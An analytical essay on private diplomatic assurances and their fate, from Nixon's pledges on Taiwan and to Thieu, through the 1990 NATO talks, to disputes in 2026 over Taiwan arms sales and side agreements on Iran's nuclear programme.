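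Nixon went further when he met Zhou on 22 February 1972. He began with five principles, the first being that there is one China and Taiwan is part of it. He added that American officials would stop saying Taiwan's status was undetermined, "if I can control our bureaucracy". He also told Zhou he hoped to complete the move to full diplomatic relations in a second term. The Shanghai Communiqué, which the two governments published at the end of the visit, was much more guarded.

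| What Nixon or Kissinger said privately | What the communiqué contained | What the private promise depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is part of China, and officials will stop calling its status undetermined | Washington "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the Strait hold this view, and does not challenge it | Nixon's control of his own officials |
| No support for Taiwanese independence | Nothing explicit | The policy of each later president |
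| Two-thirds of the forces leave after the Vietnam War | Gradual reductions as tension in the area falls; full withdrawal as the eventual aim | The end of the war and a presidential order |
| Washington will discourage Japan from moving into Taiwan | Nothing explicit | American influence in Tokyo |
| No support for a Nationalist attack on the mainland | An American interest in a peaceful settlement | A policy already in place since 1962 |
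| Full diplomatic relations in a second term | A general commitment to normal relations, with no date | Nixon's re-election and survival in office |

Nixon told Zhou that he could do more than he could say, and that he had to be able to go home and report that he had made no secret deals on Taiwan. When he landed in Washington, he announced that there had been "no secret deals of any kind". This was true in the narrow sense that Zhou had not traded anything specific for the five principles. Beijing had refused to rule out force against Taiwan, and Zhou would not promise to make North Vietnam settle. But an official in Taipei who relied on Nixon's statement would have badly misjudged how far Nixon had moved toward Beijing's position.

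The State Department was nearly as poorly informed. Secretary of State William Rogers was not at Nixon's meeting with Mao Zedong, and his staff saw the communiqué so late that their objections almost reopened negotiations. They objected that it mentioned American commitments to other Asian allies but not the defence treaty with Taiwan. Kissinger responded by reaffirming the treaty orally to reporters in Shanghai. Taipei announced that it would treat any agreement affecting its rights as void.

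Nixon won re-election but resigned over Watergate in August 1974 without having recognised Beijing. Gerald Ford, who needed conservative Republican votes in 1976, told the Chinese that he could act after the election, but he lost. Nixon's promise of full relations in his second term went unfulfilled because its timetable depended on his political strength, and Beijing could not enforce it once he had lost that strength. The risk of exposure that Yarhi-Milo describes put little pressure on a president who had already lost office.

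The broader assurances lasted longer. The American transcripts survived, and Jimmy Carter's officials read them. In May 1978 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reaffirmed the five principles in Beijing. Carter recognised the People's Republic on 1 January 1979, ended the defence treaty and withdrew the last American troops. He kept Nixon's word partly for his own reasons, because he wanted China's help against the Soviet Union. Arms sales to Taiwan remained unsettled. Carter insisted on continuing them, and Deng Xiaoping, by then China's leader, objected but went ahead with normalising relations. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which committed the United States to providing Taiwan with defensive weapons.

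### The communiqué and the comfort of August 1982

Ronald Reagan had criticised Carter for abandoning Taiwan, and by 1982 Beijing was threatening to downgrade relations unless he set a date for ending arms sales. The two governments agreed on a joint communiqué, published on 17 August, in which the United States said that it did not seek a long-term policy of selling arms to Taiwan. It said that sales would not exceed the level of recent years "either in qualitative or in quantitative terms", and that it intended to reduce them gradually, leading over time to "a final resolution". China described peaceful reunification as its fundamental policy.

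Reagan set out his own interpretation of the document the same day, in a short memorandum to his secretaries of state and defence. He wrote that American willingness to reduce arms sales was "conditioned absolutely" on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution. The quantity and quality of the arms would depend entirely on the threat from China, and Washington would maintain Taiwan's defensive capability relative to China's. Sales could therefore grow if China's forces grew, although the published text set a ceiling on sales and provided for their reduction.

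Taipei had already received separate comfort. On 14 July James Lilley, who headed the unofficial American mission there, called on President Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, and conveyed what became known as the Six Assurances. In the negotiations with Beijing, Washington had not agreed to:

- set a date for ending arms sales
- consult Beijing on those sales
- revise the Taiwan Relations Act

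It would not mediate between the two sides or press Taipei to negotiate, and it had not changed its position on sovereignty over Taiwan.

These commitments can be reconciled on a careful reading, because a government can intend to reduce arms sales without setting a date and can make the reduction depend on peace. But Beijing had good reason to think it had secured an eventual end to the sales, and Taipei to think they would continue as long as it needed them. The arrangement let Reagan satisfy both governments and postponed the dispute over whose understanding was correct.

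Only Reagan's instruction to his own government and the exact wording of the assurances sent to Lilley stayed secret. Reagan had written to Chinese leaders that spring that he expected Taiwan's need for arms to fall as a peaceful solution came closer, so Beijing knew that he connected the two. On the day of the communiqué, China's foreign ministry publicly rejected any such connection, arguing that reunification was an internal matter, and said that "final resolution" must mean a complete end to the sales. The same day, State Department official John Holdridge described the substance of the assurances to a Senate committee.

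When George H. W. Bush agreed in 1992 to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, Beijing said he had broken the communiqué. Beijing had a strong case based on the published text, but the sale was permissible under Reagan's private interpretation if China's air force had become more dangerous.

### What declassification changed

The first Trump administration declassified the Reagan memorandum in 2019 and the 1982 cables to Lilley in 2020. People who followed Taiwan policy already knew roughly what both contained, because Lilley had described them and Congress had endorsed the Six Assurances in a 2016 resolution. Publication settled arguments about wording and gave later officials an authoritative text to cite. It also made it harder for a president to say that the 1982 communiqué plainly required cuts in arms sales, since the memorandum showed that Reagan, who approved the communiqué, thought otherwise.

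Reagan's private memorandum shows what he meant, but it could not bind Beijing. China had not accepted his condition in 1982, and the memorandum's release did not change that. Chinese officials call the Six Assurances unilateral and invalid. Publication also did not make the assurances a treaty with Taipei or an act of Congress, so a president who wishes to disregard them faces few legal obstacles beyond the Taiwan Relations Act.

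The cables also revealed a difficulty for Taipei, because the assurance on consultation is in the past tense: the United States "has not agreed to consult" Beijing on arms sales. Its literal meaning is that American negotiators had refused to concede this by the summer of 1982. Taipei and its supporters in Congress have treated it as a promise about the future, which is a natural reading because a refusal that Washington might reverse the next month would have offered little comfort. Journalists often paraphrase it as a promise too. Sim (2026), in *Trump backs 'Six Assurances' to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*, describes a commitment that Washington "would not consult Beijing in advance".

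### The arms package of 2026

This difference mattered in May 2026, when Donald Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had discussed arms sales to Taiwan "in great detail". Asked about the 1982 commitment, he said the 1980s were "a big, far distance" away, according to *Trump offered to sell arms to China, US ambassador says* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times. In a television interview recorded during the trip, he called the sales a "very good negotiating chip" with China.

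A $14 billion arms package was waiting at the time. The State Department had put it together and congressional leaders had approved it early in the year. The New Indian Express' *Trump asked Xi if China wanted to buy US arms* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the pause began after the May summit. Senators of both parties wrote to Trump that month asking him to proceed. On 23 September, hours before Xi arrived in Washington for a second summit, Mitch McConnell and three other Republican senators made the same request to the secretaries of state and defence. They also asked them to release $300 million that Congress had approved to help Taiwan buy arms.

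Officials have insisted throughout that nothing has changed. Michael DeSombre, the State Department's senior diplomat for East Asia, told a House committee in June that Beijing was "constantly talking to us" about its wish to stop the sales. He said this was "not in any way a deviation from the Six Assurances", but gave no date for approving the package. David Perdue, the American ambassador to China, said in late September that Trump and Xi discussed the sales every time they met. He cited $11 billion in sales that Trump approved in 2025 as evidence of support for Taiwan.

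The New York Times report called these conversations a violation of the 1982 assurance. DeSombre is right that listening to Chinese objections is not consultation, since Beijing has raised them with every administration. But his defence does not fit Trump's own description. A president who treats a sale as a bargaining chip is letting Beijing's response affect whether Taiwan gets the weapons, which is close to what Chiang Ching-kuo was told would not happen. The only remaining defence is that the assurance was worded in the past tense, but DeSombre did not use it and said that the assurances stood.

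Perdue also disclosed that Trump had once asked Xi whether he would like to buy American weapons himself. The White House said it had no plans to sell China any, and the State Department said the law forbids it. Perdue did not say when Trump asked or how Xi answered. He presented the question as part of Trump's argument that selling arms to Taiwan was nothing special, and it may have been a joke or a debating point. Ryan Hass, a former White House official for China, thought it would still unsettle American partners in the region.

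None of this shows that Trump has secretly promised Xi to cancel or delay the package. The public evidence shows only that Xi asked, Trump discussed it, and the sale did not go ahead. A private promise would explain that, but so would an attempt to keep Xi uncertain. The war with Iran could also explain it, since the war has drawn American weapons away from Asia while manufacturers struggle to meet demand. A Navy official has blamed the war for the pause.

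The September summit produced new trade arrangements and began an official dialogue on AI, but ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists Taiwan among the questions it left open. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had not talked much about the island. Chinese state media reported that Xi had pressed him to oppose Taiwanese independence, a stronger commitment than Nixon's private promise not to support it. If Trump did privately agree to something, Taipei may first learn of it when Washington stops selling it certain weapons.

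## Private assurances that failed or were disputed: Vietnam in 1973 and NATO in 1990

In February 1972 Nixon made private promises to an adversary, Zhou Enlai. That autumn he also made private promises to an ally, President Nguyen Van Thieu of South Vietnam. Thieu was refusing to accept a peace agreement that Kissinger had negotiated with North Vietnam, mainly because it would leave North Vietnamese troops in his country. Nixon could not get Hanoi to withdraw them, so he promised to use force if Hanoi broke the agreement.

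### Nixon's letters to Thieu

The United States, the two Vietnamese governments and the Viet Cong's provisional government signed the agreement in Paris on 27 January 1973. It provided for a ceasefire, the departure of American troops and an exchange of prisoners. Asselin (2026) points out in *From Vietnam to Iran* that it left the dispute between Hanoi and Saigon to later talks and had no means of enforcement. Nixon tried to make up for this with private pledges to both governments.

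Six of Nixon's letters to Thieu, written between October and December 1972, are in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vietnam* file. In the earliest, dated 16 October, he promised continued economic and military aid and said that a breach by Hanoi would have "the most serious consequences". He added that Hanoi had also given private assurances, which he considered an essential part of the agreement.

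The letter of 14 November contains the clearest promise. Nixon admitted that he could not get the guarantees Thieu wanted about the North Vietnamese troops, but argued that the agreement's text mattered less than what the two of them did if Hanoi attacked again. Thieu had "my absolute assurance", he wrote, that if Hanoi broke the agreement "it is my intention to take swift and severe retaliatory action". Strictly, this assured Thieu only of an intention, but later in the letter Nixon wrote without that qualification that the United States would react "very strongly and rapidly to any violation". When Thieu complained that the international commission supervising the ceasefire was unbalanced, Nixon replied that the commission was far less important than their own determination.

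Nixon did tell Thieu that the promise depended on public support. He wrote that he could not react effectively without it, and that Saigon must not look like the obstacle to peace. On 29 October he had warned that if it did, there would be "an inevitable cutoff by Congress of U.S. funds". But he presented the risk of a cutoff as a reason for Thieu to sign, and did not warn him that Congress might stop the money even if he cooperated.

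By 17 December Nixon was threatening to settle with Hanoi alone. He was also about to bomb North Vietnam heavily, and told Thieu that this was partly to show what he would do if Hanoi violated the agreement. In his *Letter from President Nixon to President Nguyen Van Thieu* of 5 January 1973, he promised to "respond with full force". About two weeks later, Kissinger cabled another presidential letter to the American ambassador in Saigon, with instructions. In *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1973), he told the ambassador not to get into long discussions and said that Thieu had to make his final decision by that Saturday.

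Asselin thinks the private assurances were key to getting both Vietnamese governments to sign. Thieu had some reason to believe Nixon, who had twice carried out his threats to bomb the North in 1972. But he had little choice, since refusing to sign would have meant losing his only major ally immediately.

### The money for Hanoi

Nixon secretly promised North Vietnam's prime minister, Pham Van Dong, $3.25 billion in reconstruction aid. The Paris agreement stated that the United States would contribute to rebuilding the North, so Nixon hid only the amount.

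Kissinger visited Hanoi from 10 to 13 February 1973 to discuss the aid. He later wrote, as quoted by the Nixon Library (1973), that he had hoped to encourage any tendency there to prefer peaceful reconstruction to more war. If Hanoi attacked, it would risk losing the aid as well as being bombed.

The text became public only when the Department of State Bulletin (1977) printed it. It mentions a further $1 billion to $1.5 billion in food and other goods. A separate understanding specified that each country would carry out the programme "in accordance with its own constitutional provisions", which in the United States meant that Congress would have to vote the money. The clause kept Nixon from promising money he had no power to give, but it also left Hanoi with a figure that Congress had not committed to fund.

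### What Congress did

Nixon's promise to Thieu also depended on Congress, though less obviously. A president can order aircraft already in the region to attack within hours, but Congress can forbid spending on the attack. A 1972 law required presidents to report international agreements to Congress, but Nixon had not told it about the letters.

In the summer of 1973 Congress passed the Case–Church Amendment, which cut off money for American combat in Indochina from 15 August. In November it passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto, limiting how long a president could keep forces in combat without its approval. Asselin blames the failure of both promises on these laws, the Watergate scandal and the fact that Nixon's guarantees were only personal and would lapse when he left office. The laws seem to matter more than the personal character of the promise to Thieu, because Nixon remained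 president for almost a year after the cutoff but could not legally have kept his word.

Hanoi could read the laws too. In 1974 Pham Van Dong said of Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, that "even if you gave him candy, he doesn't dare to intervene".

In April 1975, as North Vietnamese forces closed in on Saigon, the White House had to explain what Nixon had promised. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library holds the statement Ford's press secretary, Ron Nessen, was to read on 9 April. In it, the White House acknowledged confidential exchanges with Thieu but argued that they did not differ in substance from what Nixon had said in public. It added that "the law of 1973" ruled out a military response.

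On 30 April, the day Saigon fell, a former South Vietnamese minister, Nguyen Tien Hung, released two of the letters to reporters in Washington. The letters could no longer affect the war and were useful mainly as evidence about who had let South Vietnam down.

### Whether openness would have saved the promise

Nixon could have asked Congress to endorse the promise in January 1973. He had just won re-election by a landslide, and American prisoners were about to come home. If Congress had endorsed it, members who later wanted to stop the bombing would have had to vote to break their own word. Hanoi would also have had more reason to fear an attack. This reasoning applies Fearon's argument about public commitments to a legislature as well as a president.

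But Congress would probably have refused. Nixon's letters show that in October he already feared a cutoff, and on 5 January he told Thieu that Congress's actions since its return had borne out his warnings. Nessen's statement also supports this view, because if Nixon had said publicly that he would enforce the agreement, Congress knew of his intention when it cut off the money.

Nessen's claim was only partly right, though. He described a public policy of reacting vigorously to "major violations", while the president had promised in private letters to respond to any violation with full force. More importantly, Congress did not know that an ally had signed a dangerous agreement after receiving those letters. Some members might have felt bound by the promises, but it is hard to believe that enough of them would have voted to return to a war that most Americans wanted to leave.

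An open refusal by Congress would still have helped Thieu by showing him, before he signed, that he could not count on American bombers. He might then have rejected the agreement or planned to fight with less help. Nixon had reason to avoid this because he needed Thieu's signature, and a debate in Congress might have shown both Saigon and Hanoi that his threat was empty. Keeping the promise secret hid its weakness and helped him get the agreement.

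### What Western leaders told Gorbachev

The dispute over NATO is about what Western leaders promised. By early 1990 the Berlin Wall had fallen and West Germany was preparing to absorb East Germany. The Soviet Union still had troops there and, as one of the victors of 1945, legal rights over Germany. The United States and West Germany wanted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to accept a united Germany inside NATO.

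West Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, came up with the idea of assuring Moscow that NATO would not move east. In Herbst, Zelikow and colleagues (2024), *European Security, NATO–Russia Relations, and the Post–Cold War Order*, Philip Zelikow, who worked on European security at the White House in 1990, explains that Genscher proposed this in a speech at Tutzing in January. Genscher expected both NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to dissolve eventually into a security system for the whole of Europe. On 2 February he persuaded the American secretary of state, James Baker, to adopt the proposed assurance. An American cable two days later reported that Genscher wanted to assure Moscow that NATO would not extend to East Germany, "nor anywhere else in Eastern Europe for that matter".

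Baker met Gorbachev in Moscow on 9 February. According to the State Department's record, he said that if American forces stayed in a Germany that belonged to NATO, neither NATO's jurisdiction nor its forces would extend "one inch to the east". Later he asked Gorbachev to choose between a united Germany outside NATO, with no American troops, and one tied to NATO, with assurances that the alliance's jurisdiction would not move eastward.

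The Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and James Baker* (1990), contains much the same question. In it, Gorbachev replies that "a broadening of the NATO zone is not acceptable", and Baker answers, "We agree with that." Censors removed the corresponding passage from the released American text, so the evidence for this exchange comes from the Soviet version. But in both records Gorbachev declines to settle the matter that day.

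West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Kohl, met Gorbachev the next day and told him, "We believe that NATO should not expand its scope," according to the National Security Archive's *From the One-on-One Conversation of M S Gorbachev with H Kohl* (1990). Gorbachev still wanted a united Germany outside both alliances, with its own army, and compared this to the position of India or China. He asked Kohl to keep that part of their talk private.

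By then the White House was already abandoning the formula. Zelikow and a colleague had seen that having half of a country in NATO and half outside it made little sense. They drafted a letter in which President George H. W. Bush told Baker and Kohl to refer instead to a "special military status" for East Germany. Baker switched at once, but Kohl still used Genscher's formula in Moscow before giving it up later in February.

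Bush would not let Moscow decide Germany's place in NATO, telling Kohl at Camp David on 24 February 1990, "To hell with that. We prevailed and they did not." Petr Luňák, another contributor to Herbst and colleagues, notes that Bush spent most of that conversation discussing how to support Gorbachev.

### What the treaty said

The two German states and the four victors of 1945 signed the treaty on Germany in Moscow on 12 September 1990. Gorbachev got some precise written limits, with united Germany renouncing nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and undertaking to reduce its armed forces to 370,000 (FCDO, 1991). The treaty differed from the February conversations on nearly every point about NATO.

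| Matter | What Western leaders said in February | What the treaty provided |
|---|---|---|
| United Germany in NATO | Baker offered it as one of two choices | Germany was free to belong to alliances |
| NATO's defence of East Germany | NATO's jurisdiction would not move east | NATO's commitment covered all of Germany |
| German troops in the east | No specific terms | Only units outside NATO's command until Soviet troops left, by the end of 1994 |
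| Foreign troops and nuclear weapons in the east | NATO's forces would not move east | None to be stationed or deployed there |
| Poland, Hungary and others | Neither Baker nor Kohl named them | Nothing |

Even the ban on foreign troops was somewhat flexible. According to an American report published by the National Security Archive, ministers agreed on the meaning of "deployed" in a closed session on the day of the signing. A minute they attached to the treaty let the German government decide what counted as a deployment.

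The treaty that Gorbachev's government signed left out the promise not to move one inch and even allowed NATO to move east, into the one territory everyone agrees Baker was talking about.

### A broken assurance, a dropped offer or talk about East Germany

NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999 and more of Eastern Europe later. Russian leaders have called this a betrayal. *“Breach of Promise” by the West*, a paper from BAKS, Germany's security policy academy, quotes one such complaint, which refers to a May 1990 speech by NATO's secretary general, Manfred Wörner. He had said that the alliance's readiness not to place an army beyond German territory gave Moscow "a firm security guarantee".

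Most historians who think the West broke an assurance accept that it never signed one. In *Deal or No Deal*, Shifrinson (2016) uses American archives to argue that officials repeatedly gave Moscow informal assurances through the spring, summer and autumn of 1990. They described a future Europe in which NATO stayed where it was and the Soviet Union had a place, while privately keeping their freedom to expand American influence. Shifrinson argues that later enlargement therefore violated the "spirit" of the talks. In *NATO Expansion*, Savranskaya and Blanton (2017) use American, Soviet, German, British and French documents to describe "a cascade of assurances about Soviet security". In *The United States and the NATO Non-extension Assurances of 1990*, Trachtenberg (2021) concludes that the Russian allegations are "by no means baseless", but disagrees with Shifrinson's claim that Washington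 set out to mislead Moscow.

Mary Sarotte and Kristina Spohr think Western leaders briefly suggested a limit on NATO that might have covered Eastern Europe, then withdrew it. Sarotte thinks Gorbachev never got the West to promise to freeze NATO's borders, but that the February 1990 talks help explain why Russians felt wronged. She quotes a 1993 assessment in which the German foreign ministry rejected the Russian claim on legal grounds but found in it a "political and psychological substance we had to take seriously".

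Kramer (2009) takes the third view, that the talks were only about East Germany. He cites Bush, Baker and the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, who all denied that NATO membership for other Warsaw Pact countries came up. Denials made years later are weak evidence on their own, as the Cuban case showed, but other evidence supports these. In March 1990 Poland's prime minister was still telling Bush that he preferred a security system for all of Europe. In May Gorbachev told the French president that he had spoken to Baker about East Europeans who wanted to leave the Warsaw Pact and join NATO. Luňák argues that if Gorbachev had believed he had a promise, he would have mentioned it then.

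Garey's *Article Review 151* (2021) sets out Trachtenberg's reply to this view. Trachtenberg argues that officials were already discussing the decline of the Warsaw Pact in early 1990, so they could have imagined its members leaving. In his view, the talks' focus on Germany does not prove that Baker's words applied only there, and diplomacy could hardly work if governments felt free to ignore everything they had not signed. But Trachtenberg concedes there is little evidence that Gorbachev or his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, understood the assurances at the time as covering all of Eastern Europe.

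This concession seriously weakens the claim of a broken promise. The cable of 4 February shows that Genscher had more than East Germany in mind, and that American officials knew it. But Soviet leaders did not see the cable, and Genscher was describing a Europe in which NATO would fade away. By Lipson's test, Baker and Gorbachev had no agreement in February, because Gorbachev gave nothing in exchange and still opposed a united Germany in NATO.

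The records from February 1990 best fit the view that American officials made an offer and then dropped it. They fit less well with the view that Baker chose his words to refer only to military deployments in East Germany, since he had taken those words from Genscher without thinking through what they meant. Shifrinson's broader argument about the impression American officials gave during the rest of the year is harder to dismiss. It depends on whether Soviet leaders understood general talk of a cooperative Europe as a limit on NATO, and he acknowledges that it is unclear whether they believed the American proposals.

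### Power and wording

Nixon put his promise to Thieu in writing, signed it and repeated it, so its wording is not in dispute. It failed because Congress took away the money and legal authority he needed to keep it.

Baker's assurance would have been much easier to keep. NATO can admit a new member only if every existing member agrees, so any American president could have blocked enlargement. The difficulty was an ordinary commitment problem, in which later leaders had the power to break the assurance and good reasons to do so. Poland and its neighbours wanted protection from Russia, and Clinton decided to support them. In 1996, five years after the Soviet Union dissolved, his State Department reviewed the 1990 record and concluded that the treaty dealt only with Germany.

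Secrecy also mattered less in 1990 than in 1973. Nixon hid his letters from the people who could block what they promised. Genscher had announced his formula in a speech and repeated it to reporters, so the main problem with Baker's assurance was that nobody had agreed on its scope or written it into the settlement. Under Cobb and Lippmann's rule that only published terms bind, the assurance would have had no force. The Soviet government obtained a written ceiling on the German army, so it could at least have asked for a sentence about Poland. According to Luňák, Gorbachev instead spent that spring and summer seeking money from Bonn.

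Zelikow notes that there has been no real dispute over who said what since 1995, when he and Condoleezza Rice published the details of the negotiations. People still disagree about what the words meant, and Vladimir Putin has used them to help justify the invasion of Ukraine.

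## The Iran nuclear deal: secret talks, confidential inspections and disclosure to Congress

American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in 2012. The talks eventually led to a public agreement in July 2015, but Iran also made confidential arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, about how the agency would investigate Iran's past nuclear work. People complained about the secrecy of both, although the secret talks hid the fact that the two governments were negotiating, while the confidential arrangements hid how the investigation would be carried out.

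### The Oman channel

The United States and Iran had no diplomatic relations and for years had negotiated through third parties or by passing papers back and forth. Jake Sullivan, then an aide to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, later told Harvard Kennedy School that President Obama wanted a direct channel hidden from the press. He also recalled knowing that the channel could not stay hidden, because the United States would have to present any agreement to its allies.

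Higher-level talks began in March 2013, when Deputy Secretary of State William Burns flew to Muscat. At the time, Iran's open negotiations with six powers, including the United States, were getting nowhere. According to MPR News' *How the Iran deal happened* (2013), the Iranians had little interest in meeting the Americans alone on the sidelines of those negotiations because they feared the meetings would become public. Burns (2016), in *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations*, said that starting "in the glare of publicity" would have been extremely difficult, if not impossible, after 35 years without sustained contact. Burns was defending his own channel, but Iran's behaviour supports his view, since its officials agreed to meet in Muscat after avoiding such meetings on the sidelines. However, the account of their fears also comes from American officials.

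Secrecy helped get the talks started, but the early meetings were not productive. Burns thought the first Iranian negotiators, who served under President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, were authorized only to hold exploratory talks. In June 2013 Hassan Rouhani won the presidency on a promise to engage with the West. According to Al-Monitor (2015), he apparently learned of the channel only after the election, from the outgoing foreign minister, Ali Akbar Salehi. The National reports four more secret meetings between August and October. In November Iran and the six powers concluded an interim agreement in Geneva.

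The Americans had also hidden the channel from the governments negotiating alongside them. Gulan Media's *Secret US-Iran Talks Paved Way for Nuke Deal* reports that Washington told those governments and Israel only in September, although Israeli officials said they already knew. Al-Monitor (2013) revealed Burns's role in November. By then the open talks had replaced the secret ones, so exposure could do little harm, and the allies could still object to the terms. Cobb and Lippmann had recommended a similar approach in 1918, in which private talks would lead to public commitments.

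### What the inspectors wanted at Parchin

In the 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. Iran and the IAEA also agreed a "Road-map" for resolving questions about Iran's past nuclear activities by the end of the year. The IAEA (2015) published the Road-map, but not the separate arrangements for carrying it out. One of these concerned Parchin, a military site where the agency suspected that Iran had tested high explosives for a nuclear weapon more than a decade earlier.

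Iran had kept inspectors out of the site since 2005, according to the Wisconsin Project, so the agency watched it by satellite. It saw vehicles, probable building materials, and a small extension to a building. It concluded that Iran's apparent efforts to clean up the site had probably undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there.

Such arrangements are normally confidential, because governments would be slower to admit inspectors to military and industrial sites if the details became public. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*, Amano (2015) wrote that he was legally obliged not to publish the arrangements with Iran or the hundreds made with other countries.

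In August 2015 the Associated Press published a draft of the Parchin arrangement. A source had let the Associated Press transcribe the document but not keep a copy, and two unnamed officials said the final version was no different. Under the draft, Iran would give the IAEA photographs and videos of the locations, "taking into account military concerns", and seven environmental samples, which are swabs that can pick up minute traces of nuclear material. Reuters reported in *Experts urge release of details of IAEA inspection at Iran site* that it could not verify the draft, but the Associated Press stood by its story.

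Critics objected that Iran, the country under suspicion, would be collecting the evidence. Inspectors usually take such samples themselves, and the Wisconsin Project read the draft as denying them physical access to Parchin. Amano replied that the arrangements were technically sound and did not hand responsibility for inspections to Iran. In a paper published by SIPRI (2016), a Swedish peace research institute, former IAEA official Tariq Rauf called it unusual but "by no means technically compromising" for Iranian technicians to take the swabs while inspectors watched in person and filmed. In a version on the Arms Control Association's website, he also argued that no state can be confident of erasing every trace of nuclear material from a place where it has used it.

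Rauf's defence depends on inspectors being present, which the critics thought the draft ruled out. The two sides were judging different procedures, and the public had no official text to show which was real. Rauf's point about traces also applies only to nuclear material. A test of explosives alone might have left none, so Iran's building work could still have destroyed useful evidence.

### What the dispute did to support for the deal

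In May 2015, Congress had passed a law requiring the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran, including side agreements. Obama sent the deal on 19 July without the IAEA's confidential arrangements. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015) assumed that his submission was complete when it calculated the review timetable, but noted that people had questioned this.

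The Volokh Conspiracy's *It is not a 'side deal'—it is a part of the deal* argues that the submission to Congress was incomplete, so the review period had not begun and Obama could not lift the sanctions. Iran had promised in the main agreement to carry out the Road-map, and some American commitments depended on its doing so. The Parchin arrangement implemented the Road-map, so it at least counted as "implementing materials", which the law also covered. The law professor Rob Howse replied that Congress had asked only for commitments by the United States, which was not a party to the Parchin arrangement. Others argued that the president could not submit documents he did not have.

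The wording of the law favours the critics, because it defines an agreement to include a long list of related documents. But an American statute could not release the IAEA from its duty of confidentiality. The House of Representatives adopted the critics' view in a resolution that September, but opponents of the deal in the Senate lacked the votes to block it.

The dispute let opponents attack a largely published agreement as a secret one, and its defenders had no text to cite in reply. It is much less clear that the dispute changed many votes. Congress had demanded to see any side agreements two months before the deal existed, so the distrust came before the dispute. When Donald Trump withdrew in 2018, he complained that the deal had "lifted crippling economic sanctions on Iran in exchange for very weak limits", as quoted by Lillis, Cohen and Holmes in *Secret US-Iran proposals reveal fragile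 path toward broader nuclear deal*. Those limits were already public, so full disclosure of the Parchin arrangement would not have answered his complaint.

### Who must be told

The main American disclosure law is the Case–Zablocki Act of 1972. Congress passed it after a subcommittee discovered military aid and base agreements that officials had made without Congress's knowledge, according to *International Commitments* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. Nixon's promises to Thieu that autumn still went unreported. The original act did not cover non-binding commitments, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* explains. The Iran deal was non-binding, so Congress needed a separate law to be sure of seeing it. In 2022 Congress extended the Case–Zablocki Act to some non-binding instruments, effective September 2023.

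| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Classified reporting | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case–Zablocki Act, 1972 | Binding agreements other than treaties | To Congress within 60 days of taking effect | Yes, to two committees sworn to secrecy | Non-binding commitments |
| The same act since 2023 | Binding agreements, and non-binding ones that could significantly affect foreign policy or that a committee leader asks about | To Congress monthly; to the public within 120 days of taking effect | Yes, in an annex; no duty to publish classified texts | Non-binding instruments under military or intelligence authority; perhaps spoken ones |
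| Iran review law, 2015 | Any American agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, binding or not, with side agreements | To Congress within five days | Yes, in an annex to a report on verification | Other countries and subjects; weak enforcement |
| United Nations Charter, Article 102 | Treaties and other binding agreements of member states | As soon as possible | None | Non-binding commitments; a limited penalty |

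The current version of the act, in the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, expressly covers side letters and side agreements. It also requires officials to write down the substance of binding oral agreements. But the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) points out that Congress included no such explicit rule for non-binding oral promises. Robert Kennedy's promise about the missiles in Turkey might fall into that gap today. The exemption for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies is wider, because it excludes their non-binding instruments from the act, however important.

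Committee leaders can request the text of a non-binding arrangement, but only if they suspect it exists. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States. The secretary of state had already announced the arrangements, and the State Department supplied the diplomatic notes in its report for May.

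Congress often learns of agreements late, even when the act plainly applies. GAO found that the State Department reported 90 of 311 agreements and instruments late between October 2023 and March 2025. Congress learned of one about five months after officials concluded it. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time. The publisher of *Lawfare*, a website on national security law, has sued over late and missing texts, and in August 2026 a federal judge let most of the case proceed.

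The Charter's rule is weaker than that of the League of Nations Covenant, under which an unregistered treaty was not binding at all. Under the Charter, an unregistered treaty still binds the governments that made it, but they cannot rely on it before the International Court of Justice. Two governments that want to hide a bargain are unlikely to argue about it in open court, so losing that right matters little to them.

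### The 2015 law in 2026

Congress gave itself more power over any nuclear deal with Iran in the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*. The president may not lift statutory sanctions during a 30-day review period, or 60 days for a deal submitted in the summer of 2015. The secretary of state must assess whether the United States could detect cheating, assuming that Iran would use every method of concealment the agreement did not expressly forbid. But a deal can take effect without a vote of approval. To keep the sanctions in place, Congress has to pass a resolution against the deal, and the president can veto that resolution.

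The law has no expiry date, and it became awkward for Trump. On 17 June 2026 he and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum providing for sanctions relief, the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz and 60 days of talks on a nuclear agreement, according to WilmerHale's *New Iran Authorization Implements Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). The White House sent Congress the text the next day. Vice President JD Vance then acknowledged that there were also "gentlemen's agreements", some in writing. Lillis and colleagues report that officials denied knowing of any side deals but told lawmakers about an unpublished letter in which Iran invited the IAEA to inspect.

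In *Why Hasn't the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), law professors Duncan Hollis and Orde Kittrie wrote that, by 1 July, they had found no sign that Congress had received the letter, the written understandings, the verification report or the president's certification. The Treasury had also licensed sales of Iranian oil on 22 June without waiting 30 days.

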